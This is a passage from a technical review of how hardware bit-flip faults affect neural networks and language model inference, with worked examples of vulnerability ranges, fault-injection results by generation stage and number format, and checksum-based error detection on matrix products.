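Semi-analytical methods combine calculation with some runs of the network. *DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) determines vulnerability ranges, the values of a neuron's output that would change the network's result. Once a neuron's range is known, arithmetic can replace many fault injections.

Suppose a neuron stores the number 3 as an unsigned 8-bit integer, and the predicted class changes if the value exceeds 40. Flipping each of the eight bits separately gives 2, 1, 7, 11, 19, 35, 67 and 131. Only the last two exceed 40, so we know that two of the eight flips change the class without running the network for each one. Repeating this for many neurons and pictures gives a vulnerability factor, the share of flips that change the result.

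*DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to larger networks, for which conventional fault injection is too slow. Unlike the 2017 theorem, the approach uses the trained network's response to real pictures, so it can take masking into account. However, its results apply only to the kinds of fault and picture analysed.

BinFI also searches for the boundary between harmless and harmful values, so its results suggest how well such predictions can match injection. They agreed closely with complete injection except in the network with local response normalization, where BinFI marked many harmless bits as critical. A vulnerability range could similarly include harmless values if the harmful values did not form one continuous interval.

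Agreement with injection is also a limited test when both methods assume the same fault. Mahmoud and colleagues describe analytical models as a way to reduce the computation that injection requires, but a calculation can do that without representing the hardware any more accurately. If a particle strike corrupts a whole block of outputs on a GPU, a range calculated for one neuron at a time can be exact for single flips and still underestimate the chip's failure rate.

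## Hardware errors in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and in most fault experiments it picks the one with the highest score. Each step is therefore a classification. But the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one wrong token can change all the text after it.

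A language model processes all the tokens in the prompt together before it generates an answer. Each layer stores numbers for every token in the KV cache, a memory the model uses to generate each new token. An error during prompt processing can stay in this cache and affect the whole answer.

Multiple-choice tests resemble image classification because the answer is a single letter that is either right or wrong. A solution to a maths problem can be written correctly in many ways, so comparing it with the fault-free text does not show whether it is still right.

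### One flip at three stages

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) built a tool, LLMFI, to find out when a fault does the most harm. They tested three pretrained models that had 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and used 16-bit floating-point numbers: Phi-3.5-mini from Microsoft, a chat model from DeepSeek, and Gemma from Google. Nine of the 13 tasks were multiple-choice, and the other four required maths solutions or computer programs.

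The group ran each question ten times and flipped one bit in each run. A computation fault changed one activation in one pass through the network, while a memory fault changed a weight, which stayed wrong for the rest of the answer. The group injected these faults while the model read the prompt, produced the first token, or produced a randomly chosen later token. Models normally read the prompt and produce the first token in one pass, but LLMFI processes the last prompt token separately.

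The table shows the average accuracy of the three models, in percent, with computation faults before the slash and memory faults after it.

| Task | No fault | Reading the prompt | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 76.31 | 75.73 / 74.93 | 73.41 / 75.82 | 76.22 / 76.31 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.71 | 82.81 / 82.05 | 79.47 / 83.12 | 83.71 / 83.71 |
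| GSM8K (school maths) | 61.22 | 60.39 / 59.29 | 59.97 / 59.02 | 60.47 / 60.23 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43 | 40.18 / 38.23 | 38.48 / 37.43 | 41.99 / 41.85 |

In multiple-choice tasks, the first token is the answer, so later faults have almost no effect. The most damaging faults in these tasks are computation faults at the first token, which lower the BoolQ score by 4.2 points. In tasks with written answers, memory faults do more harm than computation faults at nearly every stage, probably because the wrong weight affects every token that follows.

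These figures describe the effect of a fault at a given stage, not how often faults occur there. The first-token step is very short, and running it twice lengthened the wait for the first token by only 3.37%. If computation faults occur evenly over time, most of the expected loss comes from the rest of the prompt, even though a fault there does less damage on average. The first-token step contributes about 0.03 × 4.24 ≈ 0.13 points to the expected BoolQ loss per fault, and the rest of the prompt contributes about 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.87.

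Huang and colleagues propose a protection that generates the first token twice and compares the results. It detected 82.20% of the faults that lowered accuracy. But the second attempt reuses the KV cache, so a damaged cache can produce the same wrong token twice. The detection rate would probably be lower if faults hit the prompt stage in proportion to its length.

In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that errors did more harm while the model was processing the prompt than while it was generating the answer. They tested a Llama 2 model that used 8-bit integers on summarizing articles and solving maths problems. They attribute the difference to the cache. In the LLMFI tests, flipping a bit directly in the cache lowered accuracy on ARC by only 0.23 to 0.78 points on average. But the harm varied greatly between layers. Phi's accuracy was 82.50% with faults in one layer's cache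 and 73.33% with faults in the next layer's cache.

### How a written answer goes wrong

*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports an average relative performance loss of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on written ones, across more than 13 million fault injections. In one example, a fault changed a plus to a minus in the second step of a maths solution, and the model continued from the wrong number and gave a wrong final answer.

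A model can also recover from faults in its reasoning. When the group injected computation faults only into the reasoning that precedes an answer, the final answer hardly ever changed. Faults did more harm when the group told the model to skip the reasoning and give only the result. A token's importance depends on its place in the argument. When Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at each of several points in one maths solution, accuracy stayed near 100% at most points but fell by up to 10% at two.

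The kind of failure also changes with the number of errors. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes garbled tokens, drift from one language into another, faulty reasoning in fluent text, and answers that stop too early. Faulty reasoning dominated at low bit error rates and garbled tokens at high ones.

At the lowest error rate tested, one wrong bit in 10^12, most of the faulty reasoning must be mistakes that the model makes even without hardware errors. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so it would contain 0.11 wrong bits on average, and about nine runs in ten would contain none.

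### When any changed token counts as corruption

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults at the instruction level by flipping bits in the registers of an Nvidia A100 while it ran six small models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. They counted a run as silent corruption if even one token differed from the fault-free output.

Suppose a model is asked how many of 12 pens remain after someone gives away 2. Without a fault, it writes "12 − 2 = 10, so 10 pens remain." One fault changes this to "Taking 2 from 12 leaves 10 pens." Another changes it to "12 − 2 = 9, so 9 pens remain." Both faults count as silent corruption, but only the second lowers accuracy. Counting changed tokens would not identify the harmful fault, because the correct rewording differs more from the original than the wrong answer does.

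The gap between the two measures can be large. Sun and colleagues tested a translation model made of several sub-networks, with a router that picks two of them for each token. Faults in the router changed its choice in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs had at least one changed token. At least 37% of all runs were therefore corrupted by the rule of Chai and colleagues, but the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell by 2.1%.

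With one flipped bit, 21.7% of the runs on the A100 crashed or produced a changed token, and most of these were crashes. In a separate batch of 3,000 runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent corruptions. If that is the total for all six models, the corruption rate is about 1.1%, which leaves a crash rate of around 20%. This estimate fits the results for single bit positions, where flips in the lowest bits caused crashes in about 17% of runs and silent corruption in less than 1%.

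Most crashes came from invalid memory addresses or register numbers. Wrong addresses also caused 11% of the silent corruptions, for example by writing a correct result to the wrong place in memory. LLMFI and other software-level tools cannot reproduce failures of this kind.

With eight flips per run, 85.6% of runs crashed or changed, almost exactly the 85.9% expected from eight independent flips (1 − (1 − 0.217)^8). Chai and colleagues describe this as severe degradation as errors accumulate, but there is no sign that the flips reinforce one another.

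The choice of test can reverse the ranking of tasks. Chai and colleagues found school maths to be among the most robust tasks, while Sun and colleagues found it the most vulnerable. Chai's group included crashes and, because running a full dataset would have taken too long, used a single question that the model could answer correctly. Sun's group averaged over many questions and had no crashes.

### What carries over from image classifiers

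The top exponent bit is as dangerous here as in image classifiers. When Huang and colleagues flipped it in Phi's activations during the prompt, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.00% to 62.79%. One random flip in 16 hits this bit, which would lower average accuracy by 21.21/16 ≈ 1.3 points. The measured drop for random flips was 1.29 points, so this one bit may account for nearly all the harm. (The agreement may be partly luck, because flips in some other positions gave accuracies of up to 92.89%, well above the fault-free figure.)

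Number format matters in the same way. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in a stored weight, since error-correcting memory would repair a single flip. The 4-bit and 8-bit integer versions of Qwen2.5-7B kept almost all their accuracy. Bfloat16 was the most vulnerable format. It has 8 exponent bits, the same as 32-bit floating point, so a flip can produce equally enormous values. It also has half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit.

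Bit error rates that an image classifier tolerates can be too high for a language model. The image classifier SimpleNet lost less than a percentage point of accuracy when 0.05% of its bits, or about 22,000, were wrong. In the programming tests of Wen and colleagues, garbled tokens dominated the output once the rate exceeded one in a billion, or about 112 wrong bits in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. Much of this difference probably comes from SimpleNet's integer format, but a larger model also contains more wrong bits at any given rate.

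Normalization also works differently in language models. In AlexNet, it shrank large errors and protected the network. Language models usually divide all the numbers that represent a token by their typical size. Suppose these numbers are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and a fault turns the first into 1,000. Their root mean square, a measure of typical size, rises from 1 to about 500, and the division gives 2, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. This removes the huge value but also erases nearly everything the other three numbers represented.

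This explains why Xie and colleagues found that the most sensitive calculations are those whose results go into a normalization step. Their finding is compatible with that of Chai and colleagues, who found normalization to be the least vulnerable component, because Chai and colleagues measured faults that begin inside it.

It is less clear which layers need protection. In the LLMFI tests, faults in the last three or four blocks did the most harm at the first token, while Xie and colleagues found the early layers more vulnerable during prompt processing. Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and resilience among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

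### Checksums on matrix products

Language models spend most of their computation on matrix products, and a checksum can test such a product without repeating it. Take the example used earlier for the neutron beam:

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50).

The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the first matrix by these two sums gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93, which must equal the row sums of the result, 19 + 22 and 43 + 50. If a fault turns the 22 into 30, the first row adds up to 49 instead of 41, so that row contains an error of 8. A second checksum that multiplies each column by its position can locate the error, so the chip can correct it.

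With integers, the sums match exactly unless an error has occurred, so there are no false alarms. But many errors are harmless, and repeating the calculation for each one wastes energy. Xie and colleagues' method repeats the calculation only when enough large errors occur together. In simulations of chips at low voltage, it used 15% to 36% less energy than earlier methods for most parts of OPT-1.3B, but only about 3% less for the two parts that feed a normalization step.

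Floating-point numbers are harder to check because rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on a chip without faults. The checker therefore needs a threshold, and the classical formula for it fails for long sums in 16-bit arithmetic. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) set the threshold by measurement instead. Khosla multiplied 20,000 pairs of random 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in bfloat16 on one graphics processor without injecting faults, then extrapolated from the differences in about 80 million rows to a threshold that should give one false alarm in a million products. Phi has four large weight products in each of its 32 blocks, so at that rate about one long prompt in 7,800 would trigger a false alarm, which would require repeating one product.

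Khosla then flipped bits in the finished products.

| Flipped bits | Caught with one flip | Caught with four flips |
|---|---|---|
| High exponent | 83% | 100% |
| Low exponent | 69% | 98% |
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| High mantissa | 5% | 12% |
| Low mantissa | 0% | 0% |

Across both exponent groups, the check caught 76% of single flips, short of the 90% goal Khosla set before collecting data.

The check misses errors smaller than the threshold for a row, which works out at about 13. A sign flip changes an entry by twice its size, so the check should miss it when the entry is below about 6.6 in magnitude. About 24% of entries in these products are that small, and the measured miss rate was 22%. A low mantissa flip changes a typical entry, which is about 21, by less than 1, so the check should miss that too.

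The missed errors are therefore smaller than an ordinary entry, and the experiments on bit positions suggest that such errors rarely change an answer. The check may protect accuracy better than the 76% implies, but it cannot guarantee that a product is correct. Khosla also used random matrices and did not run a language model.

Checking earlier in the calculation makes the test more sensitive. Many chips add up 16-bit products in 32 bits and round only the final result. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) calculate in *V-ABFT* that a check before this rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check after it. They set the threshold from the average and spread of the numbers in each matrix, and report that this caught every flip in the highest exponent bits with no false alarms. The checks slowed matrix products on Ascend accelerators by 12% on average. Checking before the rounding requires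 changes to the program that multiplies the matrices, and cannot detect errors that occur during or after the rounding.

Results from defective machines are less encouraging. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues tried checksums in 32-bit arithmetic on their 15 machines with silent errors and detected nothing on 14 of them. Some of those machines may have made no errors during the test, since three produced none in another of the group's experiments. During training, an average of 2.9% of the values from the attention layers were wrong on one of the other machines, and fewer than one in ten billion on another. The errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free periods, a pattern that tests with one random bit flip per answer do not reproduce.
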